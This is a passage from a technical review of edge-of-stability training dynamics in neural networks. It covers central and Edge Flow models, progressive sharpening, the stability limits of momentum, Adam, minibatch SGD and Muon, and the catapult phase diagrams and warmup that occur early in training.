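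The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and large spikes can make it depart from the actual training path. It is also less accurate for networks whose activation functions have kinks, such as ReLU, than for networks with smooth ones. It is often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, for reasons that Cohen, Damian and colleagues could not fully explain.

The central flow doesn't predict one failure that matters especially for choosing a learning rate. At very large rates, gradient descent sometimes started stably and then diverged in the middle of training. The flow never diverges this way, because its equation caps the sharpness at 2/η. It therefore describes where a run goes only if self-stabilization works.

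### Three time scales

The derivation of the central flow was informal, and in particular left open how long the averaging period should be. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, addressed this by writing the loss as g + εh. Here g is a valley with steep walls and a level floor, h is a slope along the floor, and ε is a small number. Three time scales follow:

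- The weights jump from one wall to the other at every update.
- A self-stabilization cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε updates.
- Movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε updates.

With ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 updates. Averaging over the first two leaves the central flow, which gradient descent approaches as ε goes to zero. Berthier presents this as a well-supported conjecture, because the method matches terms by size without bounding the error. The method also assumes that sharpness along the limiting path never exceeds 2/η.

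That assumption can fail. In Berthier's simplest example, the loss is ½(y + ζx)x² − ε(x + y), where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it and ζ is a constant. The sharpness on the valley floor is y, so descent along the floor steadily raises it. Without the small term −εx, x shrinks to almost zero while the run is still stable. The sharpness then climbs far past the limit before any oscillation becomes noticeable, and the correction is so large that the run diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance across the valley, which could come from the gradient, noise or rounding errors.

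The same example suggests that the damping comes from one wall being steeper than the other, by an amount set by the constant ζ. The fluctuations shrink if ζ² is above 2/9 and grow if it is below. With ζ = 0, the example is essentially the two-variable map, whose loops widened in the table. In networks, the fluctuations seem to be damped consistently when one eigenvalue is at the limit, but no one has explained which feature of the networks' losses is responsible.

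The fluctuations persist when two or more eigenvalues are at the limit. Holding several eigenvalues there requires a particular combination of variances and covariances, which a steady oscillation along one line generally can't produce. The oscillation has to keep changing to produce that combination on average. When Berthier trained a fully connected network on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.03, the fluctuations faded at first, then grew and persisted once a second eigenvalue reached the limit.

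### Edge Flow and the first overshoot

The central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η from the moment of arrival, so it misses the first overshoot. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, kept the self-stabilization cycle by following three quantities: the center w, the direction u of the oscillation and its size x. The direction turns toward the sharpest direction at the center. The other two obey

dw/dt = −½ [∇L(w + xu) + ∇L(w − xu)]

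dx/dt = (λ(w) − 2/η) x

In these equations, one update of gradient descent takes η units of time. The center follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. Because x takes time to grow after the sharpness passes the limit of 2/η, the sharpness overshoots and then swings around this limit with decreasing amplitude.

Marion tested the model on four types of network and two losses, using small subsets of CIFAR-10. On a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow predicted the training loss about equally well, but only Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot. Edge Flow's swings often differed in timing from those of gradient descent. Berthier compared several such models and concluded that they are only slightly more accurate than the central flow, because of errors in the size or timing of the cycles.

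Edge Flow is more useful for explaining the loss spike that often occurs after a run reaches the limit. When Marion raised the minimum size of the oscillation in a small network trained on 400 images, both the overshoot and the spike shrank. This agrees with Berthier's example and with the table, where a smaller displacement at the crossing leads to a larger swing. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the sharpest direction in large-scale training, but has not tested this.

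Simulating the equations in finer time steps also suppressed the spike, and the simulation stayed stable even at learning rates where gradient descent diverged. Like the central flow, an accurate solution of Edge Flow can therefore miss a real failure. Previewing a run this way also saves no computation, since even the coarsest simulation takes about three times as much as the training itself.

### The disputed cause of progressive sharpening

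All of these models assume that something pushes the sharpness up. None explains what it is, but experiments give some clues. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, report more sharpening with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches, and with smaller learning rates when the batches are small. Their simplified model reproduces these trends.

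Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, looked for the cause by varying the optimizer. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to about 1 and in large batches of 4,096 images. Each run lasted 200,000 updates. Once they had corrected the learning rate for the extra step size that momentum adds, the results of all ten optimizers nearly coincided over most of the range. They describe three regimes:

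| Learning rate | Final sharpness | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | falls as the rate increases | network and data |
| Middle | rises as the rate increases | network and data |
| High | falls in proportion to 1/η | the optimizer's stability limit |

A convolutional network and a Vision Transformer showed the same three regimes, though their curves had different shapes. Lee and Lee conclude that the tendency to sharpen comes from the network and its task, and that the optimizer only determines where the sharpening stops.

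The boundary between the low and middle regimes partly reflects how far each run got. Total training time is the learning rate η times the number of updates. For 200,000 updates of plain SGD, it is 0.02 at η = 10⁻⁷ and 20,000 at η = 0.1. When plotted against total training time, the low-rate runs followed nearly the same path, with sharpness first falling and then rising. A low-rate run may have stopped while its sharpness was still falling.

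Lee and Lee also find that progressive sharpening occurs only when the sharpness settles above its initial value, which is nearly true by definition. If the learning rate is high enough to put the stability limit below the initial sharpness, sharpness has to fall overall during the run. The absence of sharpening therefore does not mean that the network lacks the tendency to sharpen.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, propose a specific cause. Their linear network has two inputs. One varies a great deal but is irrelevant to the answer, while the other varies little and determines the answer completely. In image recognition, background color might play the part of the irrelevant input. The network multiplies the irrelevant input by ab₁ and the relevant one by ab₂, so it shares the weight a between them. The loss is

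L = ½V₁(ab₁)² + ½V₂(ab₂ − 1)²

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the inputs, and V₁ is at least 100. To fit the data, the product ab₂ has to grow to 1. As a grows, so does the network's sensitivity to b₁, and the sharpness is approximately V₁a². Learning the useful input thus makes the loss sharper in the direction of the useless one.

With V₁ = 100 and η = 0.05, the sharpness reaches the limit of 40 when a is about 0.63. Then b₁ starts to oscillate. The oscillation adds a term proportional to b₁² to the gradient of a, which pushes a back down. Meanwhile, b₂ keeps rising toward 1.58, where ab₂ = 1. The network can therefore fit the data completely without a lasting increase in a.

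Liu and colleagues prove that the loss converges to zero in this model and that the final sharpness is at most about 2/η. Their bound allows the sharpness to reach 4.71/η earlier in training, more than twice the limit. The proof restricts the initial weights and the learning rate, and it caps the size of b₁ at every update, which plain gradient descent does not do. It establishes a complete mechanism for a network with three weights, but whether large irrelevant inputs drive most of the sharpening in ordinary networks remains open.

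### What a value of ηλ near 2 can predict

Training itself drives the bifurcation parameter, ηλ, to the threshold at many learning rates. For networks that follow gradient flow until they reach the limit, Cohen and colleagues find that this happens at learning rates between 2 divided by the highest sharpness along the gradient-flow path and 2 divided by the initial sharpness. For the VGG, the range is about 0.0009 to 0.32, which includes the rate of 0.16 that trained the network 50 times faster than any stable rate could.

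Within this range, a value near 2 shows only that a run has reached the edge, not whether it will finish well or diverge later. A value well below 2 may just mean that training is slow. Calculating the upper end before training takes little computation because it requires only the initial sharpness. Calculating the lower end requires following the gradient-flow path, which takes far more computation than an ordinary run.

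The learning rate does predict the sharpness. A full-batch run at η = 0.01 that reaches the edge will have a sharpness near 200, whatever the architecture. It is harder to predict what the network has learned by then. Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a convolutional network at three learning rates, and the central flow matched the training loss at all three. At the higher rates, however, the flow's output for a test image differed visibly from the output of the network trained by gradient descent.

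## How minibatch noise, momentum and Adam move the limit

The limit of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent on the full training set, but a typical run uses minibatches, momentum and an optimizer such as Adam. Each of these changes either the limit or the kind of curvature that matters, so a stability estimate based on comparing the ordinary sharpness with 2/η can be off by a factor of ten or more.

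### Two forms of momentum

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a combination of recent ones. The averaged form is

mₜ₊₁ = βmₜ + (1 − β)∇L(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ₊₁

where β, often 0.9, is the weight on the past. At the stability limit on a parabola, whose gradient is λx, x and m both change sign at every update and keep their size. Putting mₜ = −mₜ₊₁ into the first equation gives mₜ₊₁ = λxₜ(1 − β)/(1 + β). For x to change sign, the step ηmₜ₊₁ must equal 2xₜ, which gives the limit

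λ = (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β)

With momentum at β = 0.9, the limit is 38/η, which is 19 times the limit without momentum, because successive gradients in an oscillation have opposite signs and mostly cancel in momentum's running average.

Crossing this limit has more abrupt effects than crossing the limit without momentum. With momentum, the map has two multipliers, and *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* shows that their product is β. With β = 0.9, they form a complex pair of size √0.9 at almost every learning rate up to 99.9 percent of the limit, so deviations shrink by about 5 percent per update. At 1 percent above the limit, a deviation grows by 17 percent per update, or about 2,200-fold in 50 updates. Without momentum, a deviation at 1 percent above the corresponding limit grows 2.7-fold in 50 updates.

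The heavy-ball form leaves out the factor 1 − β that the averaged form puts in front of the gradient, so its steps are ten times as large at β = 0.9. Its limit is 2(1 + β)/η, or 3.8/η. Software libraries generally use the heavy-ball form for SGD and the averaged form inside Adam, so the same η and β can describe different updates in two experiments. Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at a point further along the current direction of motion, has a limit of 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) in heavy-ball form. At β = 0.9 this is about 1.36/η, lower than the limit without momentum.

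### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β₂νₜ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ₊₁/(√νₜ₊₁ + ε)

Common values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Most versions correct the bias caused by starting the averages at zero. Weights with large recent gradients get smaller steps relative to those gradients.

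Let P be the diagonal matrix of the divisors √ν + ε. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. Suppose two weights don't interact, and the first has a curvature of 100 and a divisor of 10, while the second has a curvature of 1 and a divisor of 0.01. Their preconditioned curvatures are 10 and 100, so the second weight sets the limit even though its raw curvature is smaller.

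If the preconditioner P were fixed, Adam would be averaged momentum on a rescaled loss, with a limit of 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether the formula still holds when P changes at every update, as it does in Adam. They trained a fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam, varying η, β₁ and β₂ in turn. In each case the preconditioned sharpness rose to the predicted limit and stayed around it, even with β₂ as low as 0.9, where P changes quickly. The same happened in a convolutional network and two wide residual networks. With eight other adaptive methods, the preconditioned sharpness leveled off around each method's own limit. At extremely small learning rates, however, it sometimes leveled off below the limit.

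This regime, the adaptive edge of stability, differs from the ordinary one in an important way. With P frozen, the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising once training reached the limit. With ordinary Adam, it kept rising. At a small learning rate, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues observed this cycle:

1. Both kinds of sharpness rise until the preconditioned sharpness passes the limit.
2. The weights oscillate with growing amplitude, which produces large gradients.
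3. The large gradients raise ν and therefore the divisors in P.
4. The preconditioned sharpness falls below the limit, the oscillation dies out, and the cycle starts again from a sharper place.

At a larger learning rate, the raw sharpness also fell, much as in self-stabilization. In a wide residual network trained to a fixed loss, smaller values of η or β₂ led to sharper solutions. At the same training speed, Adam also found much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum. A preconditioned sharpness of 38/η is therefore a poor guide to how sharp the final minimum is.

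Cohen, Damian and colleagues found an opposing effect in their central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The oscillation shrinks the steps to suit the local curvature, but it also steers the weights toward regions of lower curvature, where larger steps are possible. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* that the frozen-P formula fails for RMSProp when β₂ is small. At β₂ = 0, each update uses only the signs of the current gradient's entries.

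### Minibatches and batch sharpness

With minibatches, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η. An update along the gradient g of a minibatch with Hessian H_B changes the loss on that same minibatch by about

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀH_B g

Averaged over minibatches, this change is zero when

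E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²] = 2/η

The left-hand side is the batch sharpness, the curvature of each minibatch's loss along its own gradient. It rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size tested in a fully connected, a convolutional and a residual network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images.

A model with one weight, x, shows how the full-batch sharpness can be lower than the batch sharpness. Suppose half the training examples have a loss with curvature 20 and a minimum at x = 0, and the other half have a flat loss. The full-batch sharpness is 10, so gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.2. With one example per update, the flat examples produce no gradient and the batch sharpness is 20. Each update either leaves x unchanged or multiplies it by 1 − 20η, so training is stable only up to η = 0.1. At that learning rate, 2/η is 20, twice the full-batch sharpness. Larger batches mix the two kinds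 of example, which brings the batch sharpness closer to the full-batch sharpness.

Changing settings mid-run gave stronger evidence than the plateau. When Andreyev and Beneventano cut the batch size, the loss spiked and training then settled in a flatter region, even though the cut itself did not change the full-batch loss or its sharpness. Raising the learning rate had the same effect, even with the full-batch sharpness below both the old and new values of 2/η. Raising the batch size or lowering the learning rate restarted progressive sharpening. These tests also help to interpret a jittery loss curve. Minibatch noise makes the loss fluctuate during most of training, but a small increase in η causes such a spike only after the batch sharpness has reached 2/η.

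The size of the gap between full-batch sharpness and 2/η is harder to predict. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, added noise to the two equations of self-stabilization. If the noise along the sharpest direction has variance σ², each update adds η²σ² to the squared displacement x². For the average of x² to stay at 2α/β, the oscillation must shrink a little at each update, which requires a sharpness below 2/η by

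ηβσ²/4α

Here α and β are the coefficients from those equations, and β is not the momentum coefficient. With η = 0.1, α = 1 and β = 2, a noise variance of 20 lowers the sharpness from 20 to 19. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched the gaps measured in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

σ² is inversely proportional to batch size, so the gap should be too if α and β stay the same, but Andreyev and Beneventano found no such power law. The sharpness changed little with batch size above a critical value, but fell quickly as batch size decreased below it. Its level also depended on the run's earlier settings. When they added artificial noise to full-batch gradients, randomly reweighting the training examples lowered the plateau, but Gaussian noise did not. This suggests that differences in curvature between examples matter, as in the one-weight example, and that the variance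 of the gradient noise alone does not capture them.

### Momentum in small batches

Momentum raises the limit in full-batch training but can lower it when batches are small. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) measured batch sharpness under heavy-ball momentum in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*. It settled near 2(1 + β)/η for large batches and near 2(1 − β)/η for small ones. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.004, these are 950 and 50.

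The opposite effects have a simple explanation. Momentum carries each gradient over into later updates, so its total effect on the weights is η/(1 − β) times the gradient. In a regular oscillation, the carried-over gradients cancel. Random differences between minibatches don't cancel reliably, so the noise acts as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β). For one weight whose minibatch curvature has mean a and variance s², the highest stable learning rate satisfies

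1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β))

In the example with curvatures of 20 and 0, a is 10 and s² is 100 divided by the batch size:

| Batch size | Highest stable η, no momentum | Highest stable η, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.066 |
| 19 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.319 |
| Very large | 0.200 | 0.380 |

Below a batch size of 19, momentum makes this example less stable. In real networks, the crossover batch size depends on how much the examples differ. For 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, Andreyev and colleagues found the small-batch level at batch sizes up to 16. Above that is a broad transition where neither simple formula applies, and it includes many of the batch sizes ordinarily used to train on CIFAR-10.

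Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 during a run with batches of 16 halved the small-batch limit, and the loss spiked. With small batches, someone who raises β should therefore lower η to keep η/(1 − β) about constant. Runs with and without momentum had similar sharpness when this ratio was matched, but their weights followed different paths. The evidence comes from small image networks, and no theorem yet shows that batch sharpness controls stability with momentum.

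In the averaged form of momentum, the small-batch level is just 2/η, so the 19-fold gain disappears. This also complicates the common view that Adam tolerates many settings partly because momentum raises its limit, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests. Whether the gain also disappears in Adam is unknown, but Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below 38/η and was lower for smaller batches. In translation transformers with batches of 10,240, it rose to the limit early in a 40,000-update warmup, then fell with the limit as the learning rate increased. With batches of 1,024, it stayed slightly lower.

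### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer that is increasingly common in language model training, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to about 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction the matrix contains. Each weight's update therefore depends on the gradients of other weights in the layer, whereas Adam rescales each weight's update separately.

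Adam's formula does not carry over to Muon. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) derives the rescaling matrix implied by Muon's update and measures the corresponding preconditioned sharpness in a small network on CIFAR-10. This sharpness rose well above the limit for momentum, yet full-batch training did not diverge.

Islamov and colleagues proposed a different measure, the generalized sharpness, which is the highest curvature over all weight changes of size 1, with size measured in a way that suits the optimizer. For Muon, the size of a change is its largest singular value in any layer. Because Muon's steps do not shrink with the gradient, the measure must be divided by the sum of the gradient's singular values. In full-batch experiments without momentum, this ratio settled near 2/η. Shrinking gradients can raise it to that level even if the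 curvature stays the same, so reaching the limit is weaker evidence about the loss surface than it is for gradient descent.

The theory is also weaker. On a quadratic loss, a generalized sharpness below 2/η guarantees convergence for the unnormalized version of the method. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) points out that above 2/η, the proof shows divergence only from starting points on one particular line.

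Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested the measure on language models in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026). In a 130-million-parameter model trained without momentum, it approached 2/η at all four learning rates. The curvature along the actual updates was much lower, but high enough that an average update left the loss about unchanged, though the loss still fell over the long run. When they doubled the learning rate partway through, an average update at first raised the loss, but the run finished with a lower validation loss than the one at the original rate. A learning rate can therefore be useful even when it is too high for an average update to lower the loss.

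### Measuring the limit on a large model

Measuring a network's sharpness requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector repeatedly, sometimes hundreds of times. Fast attention software often cannot do this, and most studies have stopped at around 10 million parameters. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a substitute that needs less compute. They try different step sizes along the next update to find the smallest learning rate η_c that would raise the loss, and define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. Finding η_c takes five or six forward passes, which compute the loss but no gradients.

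On a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness under plain gradient descent is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can miss a steep direction if the update barely moves along it. In small networks trained with full batches, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early on and then jumped to the limit, while the true sharpness rose steadily, so it would have given little warning. In a small language model trained with Adam and weight decay, it followed the preconditioned sharpness more closely. Weight decay changes Adam's limit from 2/η to 2/η − λ_W, which matters as little as it does in gradient descent. Kalra and colleagues also measured saved versions of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose as the learning rate decayed. That is consistent with a rising limit, but doesn't show that the model was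 at the limit.

In the table, β is the momentum coefficient (β₁ for Adam), and "repeated Hessian products" means the slow calculation.

| Optimizer | Relevant curvature | Limit or observed level | Cost on a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, full batch | sharpness | 2/η | repeated Hessian products; 5–6 forward passes for critical sharpness |
| Heavy-ball momentum, full batch | sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | repeated Hessian products |
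| Averaged momentum, full batch | sharpness | (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β) | repeated Hessian products |
| SGD | batch sharpness | 2/η | one Hessian product for each of many minibatches |
| SGD with heavy-ball momentum | batch sharpness | from 2(1 − β)/η for small batches to 2(1 + β)/η for large ones | same as for SGD |
| Adam, full batch | preconditioned sharpness | (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β) | repeated Hessian products; 5–6 forward passes for critical sharpness |
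| Adam, minibatches | preconditioned sharpness | usually below the full-batch limit; no formula | same as for full-batch Adam |
| Muon without momentum | generalized sharpness divided by the sum of the gradient's singular values | about 2/η | repeated Hessian products in a search that may miss the maximum |

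## Phase diagrams of early training by learning rate, depth and width

The sharpness at a network's random initial weights, λ₀, can be measured before the first update. Many networks train well at several times 2/λ₀, the highest learning rate that a strict stability limit would allow at the start. Their loss jumps during the first few updates, which is called a catapult, and the weights then land in a flatter region, where training continues. Several groups have mapped the settings at which catapults happen, using little more than λ₀ and the network's depth and width.

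### A catapult with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and fit it to one example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)². At every minimum uv = 1 and the sharpness equals u² + v², which is also a rough measure of curvature elsewhere. With η = 0.95 the stability limit is 2.11. A run that starts at u = 1.607 and v = 0.400 goes as follows:

| Update | u | v | Loss | u² + v² | u² − v² |
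|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 2.74 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 3.93 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.13 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.014 | 2.34 | −0.25 |
| End of training | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0 | 2.01 | −0.22 |

The loss rises tenfold in two updates, then collapses, and the run settles at a minimum with a sharpness of 2.01, just below the limit.

The last column explains the flattening. Each update multiplies u² − v², the imbalance between the weights, by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². With a tiny learning rate this factor stays close to 1, so the imbalance would stay at 2.42 and the run would end at a minimum with a sharpness of 3.14, which is unstable at η = 0.95. In the catapult, the third update starts from a large error and cuts the imbalance from 1.33 to −0.25, so the high loss itself moves the weights to a flatter minimum. The flattest minimum here has perfectly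 balanced weights and a sharpness of 2, so above η = 1 a catapult has no stable minimum to reach.

### Thresholds in a wide linear network

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out the mechanism for a network with n hidden units, no nonlinearity and a target of zero. Let f be the output and λ the sum of the squared weights divided by n. The exact updates are

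fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

When n is large, the terms divided by n hardly matter at first. If ηλ₀ is below 2, f shrinks to zero and the curvature λ stays about constant. If ηλ₀ is between 2 and 4, f grows. At ηλ₀ = 3, its size doubles with every update, so it reaches √n after about five updates with 1,000 units and about ten with a million. From then on, λ falls appreciably because ηλ − 4 in the second equation is negative, and the run converges once λ is below 2/η. If ηλ₀ is above 4, the growing output raises λ instead and the run diverges.

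The model thus predicts catapults for learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error. Their λ₀ was the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small update changes the outputs. This eigenvalue approximates the sharpness in wide networks. The experiments agreed well with the lower threshold, but the upper threshold was about 12/λ₀ for networks with ReLU activations, a value they fitted to the experiments and could not derive. During a catapult, the loss rose for fewer than ten updates.

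In experiments with a fixed number of updates, test accuracy was always best in the catapult range. That comparison favors large learning rates, because runs with small rates make less progress. With the product of learning rate and number of updates held equal and the rate lowered at the end, a wide residual network was still most accurate at rates above 2/λ₀. A convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum rate and did not correlate with curvature.

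### Four phases

Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep neural networks*, added depth and width to the map. They write the learning rate as η = c/λ₀, with λ₀ now the sharpness itself, so that c = 2 is the stability limit at the start. For each network they ran ten updates at a series of learning rates about 7 percent apart and recorded three thresholds:

- c_loss is the smallest c at which the loss rises above its initial value.
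- c_sharp is the smallest c at which the sharpness rises above its initial value.
- c_max is the largest c at which the loss stays below 100,000.

| Phase | Range of c | Early loss | Early sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness reduction | below c_loss | falls | falls |
| Loss catapult | c_loss to c_sharp | rises, then falls | falls |
| Loss and sharpness catapult | c_sharp to c_max | rises, then falls | rises, then falls |
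| Divergence | above c_max | grows without limit | not applicable |

Two convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error, show how far the thresholds can move:

| Network | c_loss | c_sharp | c_max | c_max / c_loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, width 512 | 2.82 | 5.65 | 17.14 | 6.1 |
| 10 layers, width 128 | 36.75 | 39.39 | 48.50 | 1.3 |

In the deep, narrow network, the loss does not rise until the learning rate is 18 times the stability limit. At that point, the learning rate is within a third of the rate at which training diverges. In the shallow, wide network, the loss rises soon after the learning rate passes the limit, but the rate can increase sixfold before the run fails. An early jump in loss therefore means that training is close to diverging in the deep network but not in the shallow one. The deep network's c_loss and c_sharp are neighboring values in the series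 of rates tested, so the experiment barely separates them.

The stability limit can affect sharpness even when it has no visible effect on the loss. Kalra and Barkeshli measured the sharpness again at update 200/c, when it had temporarily leveled off. For c below about 2, the sharpness hardly depended on the learning rate. Above that, it dropped steeply as the learning rate increased, in networks of every depth and width they tried. A deep network at c = 10 therefore moves to a flatter region while its loss falls steadily.

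The linear model suggests an explanation. The term η²f²/n in its first equation has the opposite sign to −ηλ, so it weakens the overshoot, and in a narrow network it is large from the first update. In simulations, the three thresholds were 2.1, 2.6 and 4.0 at width 512, and 3.74, 4.63 and 4.93 at width 2. As in the real networks, c_loss moves up toward c_max. The shift is much smaller than in the deep convolutional network, but a model with one hidden layer cannot show the effect of depth.

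The same term vanishes if the initial output f is zero. Kalra and Barkeshli made it zero in real networks by setting the last layer's weights to zero or by subtracting the initial output. The average c_loss then no longer depended on depth or width. A network designer can use either method to remove much of the uncertainty about the first threshold.

Many catapults evidently end in the same valley where they began, although the name suggests a leap to another one. Kalra and Barkeshli measured the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the weights after ten updates. In the shallow network, the loss along this line rose above its initial value only when c was at least 5.65, which is also where the sharpness began to jump. In the deep network, it never rose above its initial value.

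### Scatter between initializations

The phase diagrams show averages over ten random initializations. Results vary more around those averages in deeper or narrower networks, and the initial weights contribute more to this variation than the order of the training examples does. The three thresholds kept the same order in nearly every run, with exceptions where their averages merge.

For fully connected networks, Kalra and Barkeshli put the method's limit at a depth-to-width ratio of about 1/16, above which random fluctuations hide the underlying pattern. A 16-layer network would therefore need at least 256 units per layer. The ratio fits their cross-entropy results, where 16-layer networks became noisy at widths of 256 and below. With squared error, the sharpness became visibly noisier only at widths of about 64 and below.

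The choice of loss function also moves the boundaries, so a threshold measured with one loss function is a poor guide to the threshold with another. With cross-entropy, the loss of wide, fully connected networks first rises at a value of c between about 4 and 8. Narrower networks generally have a lower c_max with cross-entropy, but with squared error their c_max can be higher or lower.

### The two-layer linear model with a nonzero target

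A target of zero leaves something out. In the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, the curvature can only fall in any run that converges, so progressive sharpening never occurs. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, gave the model a target y above zero and an adjustable effective width m. With an input of length 1 and an error r = f − y, the updates become

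rₜ₊₁ = rₜ [1 − ηλₜ + (η²/m) rₜ(rₜ + y)]

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (η/m) rₜ² [ηλₜ − 4(rₜ + y)/rₜ]

The two-weight example is the case m = 1, y = 1. When the output is positive but too small, r is negative and the second bracket is positive, so the curvature rises. This is why u² + v² went up in the first row of that example.

These two equations reproduce the sequence seen in many real networks: an early fall in sharpness, a plateau, progressive sharpening and the edge of stability. The early fall comes from a saddle point where all weights are zero. A run that starts with large weights first moves toward the saddle, slows near it, and then moves away as sharpness rises. A run that starts with small weights begins near the saddle and shows only the rise.

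ReLU networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images behaved the same way. With large initial weights, the sharpness mostly fell, and it had not reached the limit of 2/η even when the loss was below 10⁻⁵. Under the maximal update parameterization (μP), a scaling scheme meant to let settings carry over between widths, the sharpness rose from the start until it reached 2/η. Whether a network shows an early drop in sharpness therefore depends heavily on the scale of its initial weights.

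The model has a critical learning rate of √m/y, above which every point of zero loss is unstable. In the two-weight example, this rate is 1, as found earlier. Above the critical rate, u and v become equal, and each then follows the same map as the single weight in Hofmann's double well. The period doublings therefore occur at the same multiples of the critical rate that Farid measured for the double well. With m = 1 and y = 2, Kalra, He and Barkeshli observed this sequence from η = 0.5 up to about 0.8, where runs began to diverge.

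Period doublings are less clear on real data. A two-layer linear network went through clear period doublings when trained on 5,000 random examples, but when it was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, its sharpness values filled dense bands and fluctuated slowly. Kalra, He and Barkeshli attribute part of the difference to correlations in the inputs, because random data with image-like correlations also produced dense bands. Nonlinear networks produced these bands even on synthetic tasks where linear networks had shown clear doublings. An experimenter therefore can't estimate where chaos will begin in an ordinary network by counting doublings.

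The model has two other limitations. Above the critical rate, its loss keeps oscillating, whereas a real network's loss falls over the long run because the network can still make progress in other directions. At m = 1, the learning rates that cause catapults are close to those that cause divergence, so the two-weight example needs suitable starting weights.

### Warmup

Most practitioners avoid a large first catapult by using warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually to its target. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, conclude from experiments on fully connected, residual and transformer networks that warmup mainly helps by letting a network tolerate a higher target rate. It does so by reducing the sharpness before the learning rate reaches that target. They analyze warmup with the self-stabilization equations of Damian and colleagues, modified so that the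 learning rate grows and the natural drift in sharpness can be negative.

If the sharpness falls on its own during warmup, the learning rate takes longer to reach the stability limit. In one experiment, a fully connected network had a target rate of 32/λ₀, 16 times the initial limit. Without warmup, training diverged. With 64 updates of warmup, the learning rate reached the limit within ten updates, and separate catapults followed, each lowering the sharpness. With 1,024 updates, most of the reduction in sharpness happened without instability, and the catapults were later and smaller.

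If the sharpness λ rises on its own during warmup, the product ηλ climbs to about 2, because the learning rate η is rising too. It stays near 2 for the rest of warmup, as repeated small catapults lower the sharpness while the learning rate increases. Networks that behave this way, including standard transformers with normalization layers, start in a flat region and so benefit less from warmup.

Kalra and Barkeshli found that the choice of target learning rate affected final performance much more than the length of the warmup. For a given target, a longer warmup helped only slightly, mainly by keeping the run farther from failure. With Adam, the preconditioned sharpness tends to start high, even with large batches. If a run is too unstable, its loss often stops improving rather than diverging, and the effects of the instability may persist in Adam's running averages. Changing the starting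 value of Adam's running average of squared gradients lowered the initial preconditioned sharpness and gave benefits similar to warmup.

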